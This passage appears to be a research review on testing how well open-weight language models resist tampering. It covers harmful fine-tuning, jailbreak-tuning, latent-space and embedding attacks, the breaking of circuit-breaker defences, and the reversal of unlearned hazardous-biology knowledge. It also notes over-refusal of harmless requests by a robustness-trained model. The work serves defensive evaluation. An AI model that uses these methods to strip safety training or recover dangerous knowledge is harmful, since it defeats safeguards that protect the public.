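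For each set of trials, Hossain and colleagues reported the highest harmfulness score among those in which the model lost no more than 10% of its general ability. Each model's highest score across all nine attacks was above 0.74. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90.

Jailbreak-tuning that set the model's goals against each other had the highest average harmfulness score, 0.84, and the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. The embedding attack raised harmfulness comparatively little in the larger models, though it might have done better with 40 trials of its own.

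The results probably extend to bigger models. In a smaller search of 30 trials with only 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86.

The lower scores belonged mainly to small models. The smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 across malicious attacks and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.84, but their refusal rates were almost the same, at 12% and 10%. The small model complied about as often but gave worse answers. Its lower score is reassuring about misuse, but it is little evidence of how well the safety training held.

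Whether 40 trials per attack is severe but plausible depends on the attacker. At $10 a trial, the full search would cost about $3,200 per model, which a group with $50,000 could easily afford. A hobbyist with $200 couldn't pay for the search but could copy settings that someone else had found and published.

### The limit on lost ability as a plausibility condition

The 10% limit rules out attacks that would leave the attacker with a useless model. In the terms used for bank stress tests, TamperBench carries out a forward search:

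maximise harmfulness, subject to (a₀ − a₁) / a₀ ≤ 0.10

Here a₀ is the model's accuracy on a general test before the attack and a₁ is its accuracy afterwards. The test is a 560-question sample of MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects and has ten options per question. Qwen3-8B scored 59% before tampering, so an attacked version had to score at least 53.1% to count.

When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit and picked the most harmful-looking result, full fine-tuning had lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%. Guessing would give 10%, so the model had lost most of what it knew. It still appeared more harmful than the versions that stayed within the limit, because specific and convincing answers get higher harmfulness scores even when their facts are wrong. Nobody who wanted practical help would choose that version, and a test that counted it would overstate what an attacker could gain.

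A bank's plausibility limit uses Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual a scenario is before anyone knows the loss, whereas the 10% limit here uses retained capability to measure how useful the result of an attack is. An attack can stay within the 10% limit and still require money or data that no attacker has, so the limit can't replace a judgement of the attacker's resources.

Hossain and colleagues describe the 10% condition as a practical safeguard against overfitting to the safety measure, but they don't derive the number. Raising it to 20% increased the harmfulness scores further, most noticeably for the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Some of the models' apparent resistance at 10% therefore depended on the choice of threshold.

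The limit is also hard to apply to weak models. With 560 questions, a score near 59% has a standard error of about 2 points, well below the permitted loss of 5.9 points. The published version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the TAR defence scored only 18% before any attack, so its permitted loss was 1.8 points, barely more than its standard error of about 1.6. Asking the same questions before and after the attack removes some of this noise, but a trial on such a model may still pass or fail the limit largely by chance.

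That example shows another problem with a relative limit. The undefended model scored about 45%, so TAR had removed more than half its accuracy before any attack. Part of the drop came from the model failing to give its answer as a letter, but a more forgiving grader raised the score only to 24%. An attack on this model only has to preserve 90% of an already low score. Evaluators should therefore report a defended model's starting ability next to its resistance, because otherwise a defence could look effective when it had already ruined the model.

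### Attackers for whom the limit is wrong

An attacker who needs only one narrow skill may not care if the model forgets law, history and engineering. Hossain and colleagues compared several tests across 48 combinations of model and attack to see whether MMLU-Pro could serve as a proxy for other abilities. In the 28 cases where MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. MMLU-Pro is therefore a reasonable proxy for those skills, but changes in its scores were uncorrelated with changes in scores on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills.

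When the scenario concerns biology, the limit may therefore discard a trial that damaged the model's general knowledge but left its knowledge of biology intact, or keep one that did the opposite. The obvious remedy is to test the ability that the attacker needs. If a group wants to publish a popular model without refusals, the evaluator should test general ability. If someone wants help with one kind of experiment, the evaluator should measure skill at that kind of work and allow larger losses elsewhere.

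An attacker who tampers with an open-weight model still has the original, and could use the damaged copy only for requests that the original refuses. This weakens the case for a strict limit on damage, although having the original wouldn't help if the copy had lost the knowledge needed to answer those requests.

Some defences are meant to make harmful fine-tuning wreck the model's general ability. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed 15 recent defences and found that three rely on this "self-destruction". A test that doesn't require the tampered model to stay capable could count such a defence as a failure even when it worked, because the wrecked model might still agree to every request.

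### The same defence under weak and strong attacks

Researchers designed several of the defences in TamperBench for weaker attackers than the ones it simulates. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a weakened LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and data that was 2% harmful examples. If each step used 16 examples, as in the main tests, the model would see up to about 1,000 examples, roughly 20 of them harmful.

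They searched for the most damaging version of this weak attack on an undefended model, then adjusted the settings of two defences to resist it. Booster trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect. The second defence was a simplified TAR, whose simulated attacker takes one training step instead of the original's 64. Finally, they repeated the search for both the weak and the strong attack against the tuned models, so the defences had to resist more than the single configuration used for tuning.

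Against the weak attack, tuning Booster cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. It cut the score much less on Llama-3-8B, from 0.56 to 0.41. The simplified TAR's score fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the strong attack, every version of both defences had a harmfulness score of 0.82 or more on all three models.

Testing only the weak attack could have made Booster look like a near-complete solution for Qwen3-8B, while testing only the strong attack could have made it look worthless. Both conclusions would be partly right. A 2% share is credible for a customer of a fine-tuning service, who has to disguise harmful data, so a defence that holds at that strength has some value. With an open release, attackers have no reason to disguise the data, so the weak attack is too mild to support any claim.

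Small budgets are nevertheless common in tests of defences for open models. *Gradient Immunity* openly states that its experiments are restricted to roughly 100 harmful examples and a single large GPU.

TamperBench compares two attack strengths that are far apart and differ in both the number of steps and the share of harmful data. The comparison therefore can't show which of these differences mattered more, or whether Booster fails soon after 64 steps or only near 1,000.

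### Claimed resistance and what outsiders found

Outside tests tend to be less favourable than the developers' own. Casper and colleagues compare developers' claims of resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples with the several hundred steps withstood in outside tests, but examples and steps are different units. Hossain and colleagues restate the claims in steps, and the change of unit makes a large difference. An attack of 300 steps uses 19,200 examples at 64 examples per step, which is as many as the developers claim, but only 300 examples at one per step.

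TAR shows why headline figures are a poor guide to how much tampering a model can resist. Its developers claimed resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning, and their largest attack used 500 steps and more than 50,000 different examples. The claim matches what Casper and colleagues call the state of the art if the attack is measured in steps, but it falls among the claims they doubt if the attack is measured in examples.

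The more serious disagreement is over whether the resistance survives small changes to the attack. According to Zloczower and colleagues, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* repeated the tests of TAR and another defence, RepNoise, with different random seeds, training software, learning-rate schedules, prompt formats or data. None of these changes needs a larger budget, yet they overturned conclusions from the original papers. A figure of "500 steps" therefore applies only to the attack recipe that was tested.

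Outside figures also vary. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper said that safeguards added after the main training usually hold for "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps, fewer than the several hundred in the paper he led. Both figures summarise many experiments with different models and batch sizes, so neither can serve as a standard for how long a good defence should last.

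Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack to avoid arguments about fine-tuning recipes. They applied six defences to each of four models and fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs. Every run made three passes over the same 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. Harmfulness rose between release and the end of the attack in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

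The 72 increases varied in size, and the smallest was only 0.022. A defence called VAA kept one model, Zephyr-7B-β, at or below 0.069 throughout, but that model had started with much less general ability than the undefended version (0.425 against 0.664). Each run also used a single random seed. Still, the average increase is large, and the attacker needed only more time to achieve it.

Filtering the training data has withstood longer attacks. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without dual-use biology texts resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text. The developers ran this test themselves, and it measured missing knowledge instead of refusals, so the result is not directly comparable with TamperBench. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps to be very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs, and they point out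 that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

They think good data may be the tighter limit. The public hazardous-knowledge benchmark and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. If that is right, a budget for attacks that restore missing knowledge should specify the quality and quantity of the data first, then the number of training steps. Data would hardly limit the attacker in attacks on refusals, where a few harmful examples can be enough.

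### Why one strength is not enough

An attacker chooses the budget after the developer has released the model, so passing at one attack strength is little evidence that the model would pass at a higher one. Zloczower and colleagues adopt a recommendation from earlier research on attacks against image classifiers and other systems, which is to plot attack success against the number of iterations and check that doubling the iterations makes no difference. The earlier researchers observed that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. For tampering, the equivalent is to plot harmfulness and general ability as training continues, and to attack an undefended model in the same way for comparison. The budget at which the curve crosses a pass mark is an upper limit on the smallest budget that breaks the model.

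*TamperTest*, another testing framework, measures the model throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into one number, the "tamper resistance integral". This makes models easy to rank, but it can hide how a model's resistance changed during fine-tuning. A developer would want to distinguish a model that resists completely and then collapses from one that weakens steadily from the start, but the two might get the same score.

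For tests that use several attacks, Hossain and colleagues report both the worst-case score and the average across malicious attacks. The worst case better indicates what a persistent attacker can achieve. The average gives some idea of how much searching an attacker would need, since a model is harder to break if only one attack in seven works than if all of them do. Qwen3-4B and its base version differ by only 0.04 in the worst case (0.85 and 0.89) but by 0.08 on average (0.76 and 0.84).

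TAR is a sharper example. The defence lowered the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. But after malicious attacks, the defended model refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended one. Refusals score zero, so the defended model's average harmfulness was at most 0.62, compared with 0.85 without the defence. Looking only at the worst case would miss most of that difference, even if TAR reduces general ability too much to be worth using.

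The average depends on which attacks are on the list. Adding three weak attacks would make every model look safer, and a developer could choose the list with that in mind. The worst case cannot fall as evaluators add attacks, so it should determine whether a model passes, with the average as supporting information.

For an open-weight release, an evaluator could report at least three attack strengths: one run with public default settings, the best of about ten trials with one method, and the best of several hundred trials across many methods. Each result should state the steps, batch size, data, number of trials, the model's remaining general ability, and the grader. The grader matters because TamperBench's two graders scored the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 0.85 and 0.76 after the same malicious attacks.

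An evaluator who records all 40 trials of a random search can estimate what an attacker with ten tries would typically achieve by repeatedly drawing ten of those trials, without running more. But to find out what an attacker can do in 50 training steps, the evaluator has to run an attack designed for 50 steps. Zloczower and colleagues warn that the early checkpoints of a longer run don't show the least training an attacker would need, because the learning rate starts near zero and rises slowly.

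## The argument for testing with unrealistically strong attacks on activations

Users of a closed model cannot alter its activations, so a latent-space attack on such a model is not a plausible scenario. Some researchers still recommend running one because they expect it to expose weaknesses that a clever prompt could also exploit. They use it as a proxy attack to predict the results of attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

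### How a latent-space attack works

An attacker picks a layer and splits the model there into two parts. The first part, f, computes activations from the prompt, and the second, g, computes the probabilities of possible responses from those activations. The attacker adds a perturbation δ between the two. For a prompt x and a harmful response ỹ, the attacker solves

maximise log P(ỹ | f(x) + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

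Here P is the probability that g assigns to the response, ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation (usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and ε is the limit on that size. An optimiser calculates how a small change in each entry of δ would affect the probability of the harmful response, moves δ a step in the direction that raises this probability fastest, and shrinks δ back to size ε whenever it exceeds that limit.

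Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) use an equivalent objective in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They perturb four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own limit ε, and only at the prompt's tokens. They chose the limits by trying several values and comparing the results, so ε is a practical setting, not an estimate of what a realistic prompt could do.

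Steering is a simpler latent-space attack. It adds one fixed direction to the activations, such as the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests.

### The cost compared with searching over words

A search over words cannot make such gradual changes, because a point slightly away from one token usually matches no token. Methods such as GCG use gradients to suggest replacement tokens, then run the model on many candidates to find the best. Che and colleagues counted the forward passes (which produce an output) and backward passes (which produce gradients) that each of their attacks used.

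| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (replaces tokens) | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt (replaces tokens) | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the prompt) | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST (adds likely-sounding tokens) | 630 | 0 |
| Perturbing embeddings or a later layer | 600 | 600 |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computing as a forward pass, so a latent-space attack takes about as much computing as 1,800 forward passes. That is far less than GCG, about the same as PAIR, and nearly three times as much as BEAST. The comparison is rough because the attacks used texts of different lengths.

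The larger advantage of attacking activations rather than prompts is that it gives the attacker more control over the output. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) tried to make small models produce exact sequences of random tokens. On a model with 70 million parameters, Fort had to replace about eight prompt tokens to dictate one output token, but controlling the activations of a single token dictated about 24. Most of the difference arises because the attacker can specify more information through activations. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, while the 512 numbers that represent a token inside this model take 8,192. Per bit, the two kinds of attack were roughly equally effective.

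### Casper's argument for closed models

Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who worked on both the Che and Sheshadri studies, argues for testing even closed models under tampering because nobody can search every prompt. Structural engineers also face loads they cannot fully predict, so they build in a margin. The factor of safety is the load a structure can bear divided by the expected load, so a beam that can bear three tonnes but should only ever carry one has a factor of three. By this reasoning, a model that behaves safely even when an attacker can alter its activations should be safer still when attackers can only type prompts.

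In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturb activations to prepare for failures that developers cannot foresee, such as new jailbreaks and hidden triggers planted in the training data. They say explicitly that they are not worried about an attacker with access to the activations. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) emphasizes fine-tuning more and suggests that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could be the basis of a safety case for a closed model.

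For activations, we can state the logic precisely. Let R be the set of activations that realistic prompts can produce, and B the set that the attack is allowed to produce. If B contains all of R, then

worst behaviour in R ≤ worst behaviour in B

A developer who knows that the worst behaviour in B is acceptable doesn't need to know which prompts people will try. This argument holds only if B contains R and the search finds the worst behaviour in B. Treating a failure as a warning about prompts requires the further assumption that failures in B are related to activations that a prompt can reach.

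### Size limits leave out realistic prompts

With a size limit, B contains only activations close to those of the original request. A persuasive paraphrase may use entirely different words and have activations well outside B. Some jailbreaks also put dozens of example conversations before the request, and the model draws on all of those extra tokens as it writes. A perturbation confined to the tokens of a short request has no equivalent of these extra tokens, whatever its size.

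*MixAT* (2025) gives some evidence that this matters. It tested a version of Llama-3-8B trained to refuse under small perturbations of the input embeddings. The model refused all 40 harmful requests when asked directly, but PAIR succeeded on 70% of them, compared with 67.5% before the training. At least one of seven kinds of prompt succeeded on 82.5% of the requests, down only slightly from 90%. When the researchers instead centred many of the training perturbations on paraphrases of each request, that figure fell to 25%. The evidence is indirect, because training a model on an attack doesn't guarantee that it will resist the attack. Still, we would expect this result if paraphrases lie outside the set of small perturbations.

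As the limit on perturbation size is raised, models start to fail regardless of their safety training. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that for almost any setting of its weights, a standard transformer can produce any output if someone has free control of its input embeddings. They got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article that it could not have seen in training. The theorem means that with no size limit, there is always some perturbation that makes the model fail. It doesn't guarantee that an attacker can find the right embeddings in a reasonable time, and it doesn't apply to ordinary prompts.

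Even random noise can be too strong an attack. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) added noise to one layer at a time while models answered 100 harmful requests. They counted the attack on a request as successful if noise in at least one layer produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Noise in at least one layer works | Noise in the most vulnerable layer works |
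|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 99% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 96% | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 96% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 89% | 45% |

Instruction-tuned models have had safety training and base models have not, yet their values in the middle column are nearly the same. The noise is exactly as large as the activations, because Gu and colleagues rescaled it to have the same mean and standard deviation, though they describe the perturbations as small.

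There may be no ε large enough to cover every realistic prompt but small enough that a model could pass. This is partly because unscaled distance is a crude measure of how unusual an activation is. Casper and colleagues note that activations can vary more in some neurons than in others, so a change of 1 may be routine for one neuron and extreme for another. They tried a rescaled distance, which made no clear difference, and they kept each perturbed value within the range seen in ordinary activations.

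The Mahalanobis distance that banks use might work better for activations than for fine-tuning budgets, which have no natural variance. An evaluator can run a model on millions of ordinary prompts to estimate how its activations vary together. The distance would then measure how unusual an internal state is, but not how likely anyone is to attack the model. It would also have the same weakness as the bank models, because successful jailbreaks are rare and may not follow the pattern of ordinary prompts.

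### A weak search makes a model look robust

Even if B contained every realistic prompt, an optimiser might miss the worst perturbation in it. Like a search over prompts, the optimiser's search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, so a prompt could do more damage than any perturbation it found.

This happened with a defence called circuit breakers, which trains a model to scramble its internal representations when it starts to process harmful content. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) tested it with several attacks, including one on the input embeddings with no limit on size, which succeeded on only 15.7% of requests for a Mistral model and 9.6% for Llama-3-8B. Unlimited attacks of this kind normally succeed every time, so Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected that the search for an attack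 was at fault.

Changing the optimiser and starting it from a sentence of instructions instead of a row of the letter x raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. Generating 20 responses to each request over the course of the attack, and counting a success if any of them was harmful, then raised both rates to 100%. This involved no tuning of settings, and the same attack also succeeded every time on three other models.

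Part of the final increase came from judging more responses rather than from the optimiser. Even so, the original figures were a better measure of the attack than of the defence. Schwinn and Geisler consider embedding attacks unrealistically strong for closed models but useful as a sanity check. An evaluator can apply this check to the search by first removing the size limit. If the attack still can't break an ordinary model, the optimiser is too weak for its failures to be evidence of robustness.

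The search matters for smaller attacks too. When Gu and colleagues replaced random noise with a perturbation calculated from gradients, the attack's success rate at the most vulnerable layer rose from 41% to 82% for the instruction-tuned Llama model and from 45% to 74% for the Qwen one.

### Internal states that no prompt can produce

If the search finds a perturbation that makes a model comply with harmful requests, this is not evidence that a prompt could do the same, according to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026). The paper proves that, with probability one, steered activations do not exactly match the activations from any prompt. Intuitively, there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and shifting one point by a steering vector almost never lands exactly on another.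 This doesn't contradict Jiang and Haghtalab, because they let the attacker choose embeddings that match no token.

The theorem is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it also applies to a shift too small to change a single word of the response. A prompt can produce the same behaviour without exactly reproducing the steered activations, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

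Their experiments on three small models are more informative. They looked for the tokens whose activations came closest to the steered ones. In most cases these were the tokens of the original prompt, and the reconstructed prompts produced the usual unsteered responses. They also placed up to 64 examples of harmful answers before a request. With 32 or more examples, one model often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. Prompts and steering therefore seem to bypass refusals through different internal mechanisms.

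A latent-space attack could still be a useful proxy if models that are vulnerable by one route tend to be vulnerable by the other. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple attack that controls only the first word of the reply. For six of seven models, the simple attack succeeded on between 77% and 99.7% of harmful requests and steering on at least 98%. The exception was a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist perturbed activations, where the simple attack never succeeded and steering succeeded on 91% of requests. (They detected success by searching for stock phrases, which can overstate it.)

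In that exception, steering seems to have exaggerated a real weakness. It looks like a false alarm because a prompt attack failed, but one failed attack doesn't show that no prompt works. *MixAT* tested a publicly released Llama-3-8B trained by the same method and found that, for 40% of requests, at least one of the seven kinds of prompt it tried succeeded.

Research on image classifiers gives another reason for caution. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that altered images that fool one classifier can also fool others, but perturbations of a classifier's internal representations hardly transfer. This suggests that some internal attacks exploit quirks of a particular network. However, the study measured transfer between models, whereas a proxy attack has to predict how other attacks will affect the same model.

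### Passing tells more than failing

A model that survives an attack stronger than any prompt is safe from prompts, but a model that fails may also be safe from them. Suppose that realistic prompts can break 80 out of 100 models, and that a latent-space attack breaks those 80 and 18 of the other 20. The two models that pass are safe from realistic prompts. Of the 98 that fail, 82% are vulnerable to a prompt, which is hardly more than the 80% we would have assumed without the test.

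In practice, we rarely know that an attack on activations is stronger than every prompt. The size limit may exclude the changes that a dangerous prompt would cause, or the optimiser may have stopped too soon, as it did with circuit breakers. A pass is then much less reassuring, and the evaluator should still run prompt attacks. If even one prompt works where the latent-space attack failed, the latent-space attack was not stronger than every prompt.

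The size of perturbation needed to break each model may be more informative than a pass or fail, provided that models that break under smaller perturbations also break more easily under prompts. Experiments would need to test whether this is true.

### When the attack supplies the answer

Fort's experiments raise a different objection. If an attacker can dictate a hundred tokens of output by controlling the activations of a single token, a harmful response may come from the perturbation rather than the model. An evaluator who optimised a perturbation to make a model recite a particular recipe would not learn whether the model already knew the recipe.

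Che and colleagues respond to this by requiring one perturbation to work for many prompts. Fort's own results explain why this helps. The maximum number of tokens the attacker can dictate is approximately

t = κ × f × a / n

Here a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, f is the fraction of each token's activations the attacker may change, n is the number of prompts the same perturbation must work on, and κ depends on the model and is about 128 for one with 1.4 billion parameters. With full control of one token, an attacker can dictate about 128 tokens for one prompt but only 16 for each of eight prompts, the most prompts Fort tried. If the pattern continued, the attacker could dictate two tokens for each of 64 prompts and less than one for each of 200.

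Using many prompts therefore reduces the attacker's control but doesn't remove it. Che and colleagues optimised their perturbations on 64 multiple-choice biology questions, each with a single-letter answer. By Fort's formula, a perturbation could in principle encode all 64 answers. Scoring the model on questions not used in the optimisation is a stronger protection, because memorised letters would be right only a quarter of the time on those questions.

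A perturbation could still give the model a shortcut that works on new questions, such as always choosing the longest answer, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that hidden knowledge has resurfaced. This is less of a problem for refusals. One perturbation might make a model begin every reply by agreeing, but it cannot contain the details of hundreds of different harmful answers, so those details have to come from the model.

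### Loads lie on one scale and attacks do not

The factor of safety works for a beam because a beam that can bear three tonnes can also bear one. Similarly, a model that withstands every activation perturbation of one kind up to a size of 3 also withstands those up to 1. But a paraphrase or a long list of examples in a prompt is not a smaller version of such a perturbation. Testing with larger perturbations may therefore not show whether the model withstands these prompts, just as a harsher recession scenario would not have exposed Silicon Valley Bank's weakness.

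The engineer's ratio also needs both loads in the same unit. An evaluator could try to calculate this ratio by measuring how far known jailbreaks move a model's activations, then dividing the size of the largest perturbation the model can withstand by that distance. If the model withstood perturbations of size 6 and known jailbreaks moved its activations by 2, the ratio would be three. This would at least give a reason for the choice of ε, but the expected load would reflect only known jailbreaks. Attackers, unlike the load on a floor, also adapt to find a model's weaknesses.

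### Latent adversarial training

Developers can also use latent-space attacks to make models more robust. In latent adversarial training, an optimiser looks for the perturbation that does most to stop the model from giving a safe response, and the developer updates the weights so that the model gives the safe response anyway. With θ for the weights, y for the safe response and L for a loss that is high when the model is unlikely to give that response, the objective is

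minimise over θ: the sum over prompts of [ max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Casper and colleagues tested whether this training protects models against held-out attacks. For an image classifier facing 18 such attacks, it balanced accuracy and robustness clearly better than training on perturbed images did. For a text classifier, the improvement was only about 1% by the same measure. In some set-ups, the training made a language model more responsive to a hidden trigger.

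Sheshadri and colleagues combined latent and embedding perturbations with refusal training on Llama-3-8B. The GCG attack succeeded 19.7% of the time against the original model, 3.9% after refusal training alone and 0.9% when the perturbations were added. On an older Llama model, their method was about as robust as a defence trained on GCG prompts and needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model. The team could still find jailbreaks by hand, and Casper said in the 2025 talk that the technique had helped but had not solved the problem.

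Perturbed states that no prompt can produce are less of a problem in training than in testing. Testing on them may raise false alarms, while training on them mostly wastes some effort. But extra robustness can make a model less useful. The released Llama-3 model that *MixAT* tested complied with only 64% of a set of harmless requests designed to catch excessive refusal, compared with 98% for the original.

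Training on latent-space attacks also reduces their value as a test. A developer who trains on perturbations at four layers can expect good test results at those layers, whether or not the model has become more resistant to prompts. An evaluator would have to perturb other layers or use a different optimiser to find out whether the resistance is more general.

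## Whether attacks on activations predict other attacks

No practical latent-space attack covers every realistic prompt, so only experiments can justify using one as a proxy on a closed model. They would have to show that models vulnerable to attacks on their activations are also vulnerable to other attacks. Two studies have tested this on dozens of small open-weight models. Che and colleagues compared tampering attacks with prompt attacks. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) looked for low-compute substitutes for a compute-intensive set of prompt attacks.

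### Correlating, ranking and bounding

When researchers say that one attack predicts another, they may mean any of three things. The first is that the attacks correlate, so models that do badly under one also tend to do badly under the other. An evaluator who has run both on many models can then fit a line to the results and use the attack that is easier to run (the proxy) to estimate how often the other would succeed on a new model. The second is that the proxy only puts models in the right order. It can't provide that estimate, but a developer can still use it to pick the safest of ten training checkpoints. The third is that the proxy always does at least as much damage as the other attack, which gives an upper bound. An evaluator can then pass any model on which the proxy does less damage than the allowed limit, without running the other attack.

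The invented figures below illustrate how a proxy can serve one of these purposes and fail at the others. Each percentage is the share of harmful requests on which an attack works. The correlation measures how closely the results follow a straight line, while the rank correlation compares only the order of the models. Both range from −1 to 1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Correlation with prompts | Rank correlation | Upper bound? |
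|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | 10% | 12% | 14% | 80% | | | |
| Proxy A | 14% | 12% | 10% | 80% | 0.995 | 0.2 | No |
| Proxy B | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 0.80 | 1 | No |
| Proxy C | 90% | 88% | 85% | 86% | −0.42 | −0.8 | Yes |

Proxy A has a nearly perfect correlation because Model 4 is so much weaker than the rest, but the proxy reverses the order of the three models that a developer might consider releasing. Proxy B ranks the models correctly but makes Model 4 look almost safe. Proxy C never understates the danger, but every model would fail by this measure, including one that prompt attacks break only 10% of the time.

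### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model at even intervals during each training run and added one version that the developers of TAR had released, for a total of 65.

Five input-space attacks were attempts to bring the knowledge back. Four of them (GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST and PAIR) searched for text to add to the questions, and the fifth was a handwritten introduction that presented the questions as an answer key checked by experts. Of the six tampering attacks, one perturbed the input embeddings, one perturbed the activations at the fifth layer, one pruned 15% of the weights, and one fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text. The other two fine-tuned it on biology texts, one with LoRA and one by retraining all the weights.

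The measure of success was the rise in accuracy on the hazardous-biology quiz, where guessing scores 25% and the original model scored 70%. The table gives results for the best version from each unlearning method, judged by how much it had forgotten and how much general ability it had kept. RR is the circuit-breaker method, and LAT is latent adversarial training.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | After the best input-space attack | After the best tampering attack |
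|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

TAR looks like the exception, but it severely reduced the model's fluency. On a conversation test scored from 0 to 1, the TAR model scored 0.12, compared with 0.78 for the original. GradDiff did similar damage without resisting the attacks.

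### The upper bound came from fine-tuning

For each of the 65 models, Che and colleagues compared the better of two biology fine-tuning attacks with the best of five input-space attacks. Fine-tuning matched or beat the input-space attacks on 64 models. They do not claim the same for perturbed embeddings or activations. The proxy that best supports a cautious estimate is therefore a weight-space attack, but most of the argument for testing closed models with unrealistic attacks concerns activations.

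The bound is also very loose. On the eight models in the table, the best tampering attack scored an average of 29 percentage points higher than the best prompt attack. With a pass mark of 35%, six of the eight models would pass under the prompt attacks, and all eight would fail under tampering. Failing all eight is right for an open-weight release, because real attackers can fine-tune the model. But if the models were closed and outsiders could not fine-tune them, an evaluator who relied on the bound would reject six models that pass under every prompt attack in the study.

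The bound was also fairly easy to achieve, because on five of the eight models the best prompt raised the score by two points or less. Some of these gains may be chance, since the quiz has roughly 1,200 questions left after setting aside those used to build the attacks, which gives a score near 28% a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the other 57 models were similar, many of the 64 successes were against prompt attacks that had hardly worked. They provide little evidence about what would happen against a prompt attack that worked well.

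The bound also does not rank the models. Across the eight models, the rank correlation is about 0.31 between the gains from prompts and the gains from tampering, and about −0.16 between the final scores. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

Unlike the argument about activations, the case for fine-tuning as a bound doesn't rest on one set of attacks containing another. Fine-tuning produces a different model, and nothing guarantees that it will behave worse than the original would under a clever prompt. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct without any unlearning, the best prompt raised the score from 70% to 75%, while the best tampering attack raised it only to 71%. This exception is harmless because the model's hazardous knowledge is intact, so an evaluator can detect it without a proxy.

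### How little fine-tuning it took

Che and colleagues also attacked the best version from each method with nine fine-tuning recipes. For every method that had preserved the model's general ability, at least one recipe restored more than 30 points of quiz accuracy. They report that fine-tuning can reliably undo unlearning within 16 steps.

Their own list of settings doesn't quite match. Four of the nine recipes used 400 examples and ran for 25 or 50 steps, and the other five used 64 examples and ran for 1 to 16 steps. The strongest result doesn't depend on the longer runs, because a single step on 64 texts raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Those texts were harmless biology from the retain set, so they could hardly have taught the model the answers. Like the retraining by Deeb and Roger, the experiment indicates that the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

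Fine-tuning gives an upper bound with little compute because the runs are short. The recipes needed at most a few dozen forward and a few dozen backward passes, although one pass may cover a batch of 64 examples. GCG needed thousands of forward passes. A developer with access to the weights therefore has little reason to choose a latent-space attack over fine-tuning if it only wants a pessimistic estimate.

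### What the latent-space attacks correlated with

Perturbing the embeddings or activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on encyclopedia text all tended to restore the most knowledge in the same models where prompts did. The two biology fine-tuning attacks followed this pattern less consistently. An evaluator trying to identify the unlearned models most exposed to prompts might therefore learn more from a mild attack than from one that recovers the knowledge almost every time.

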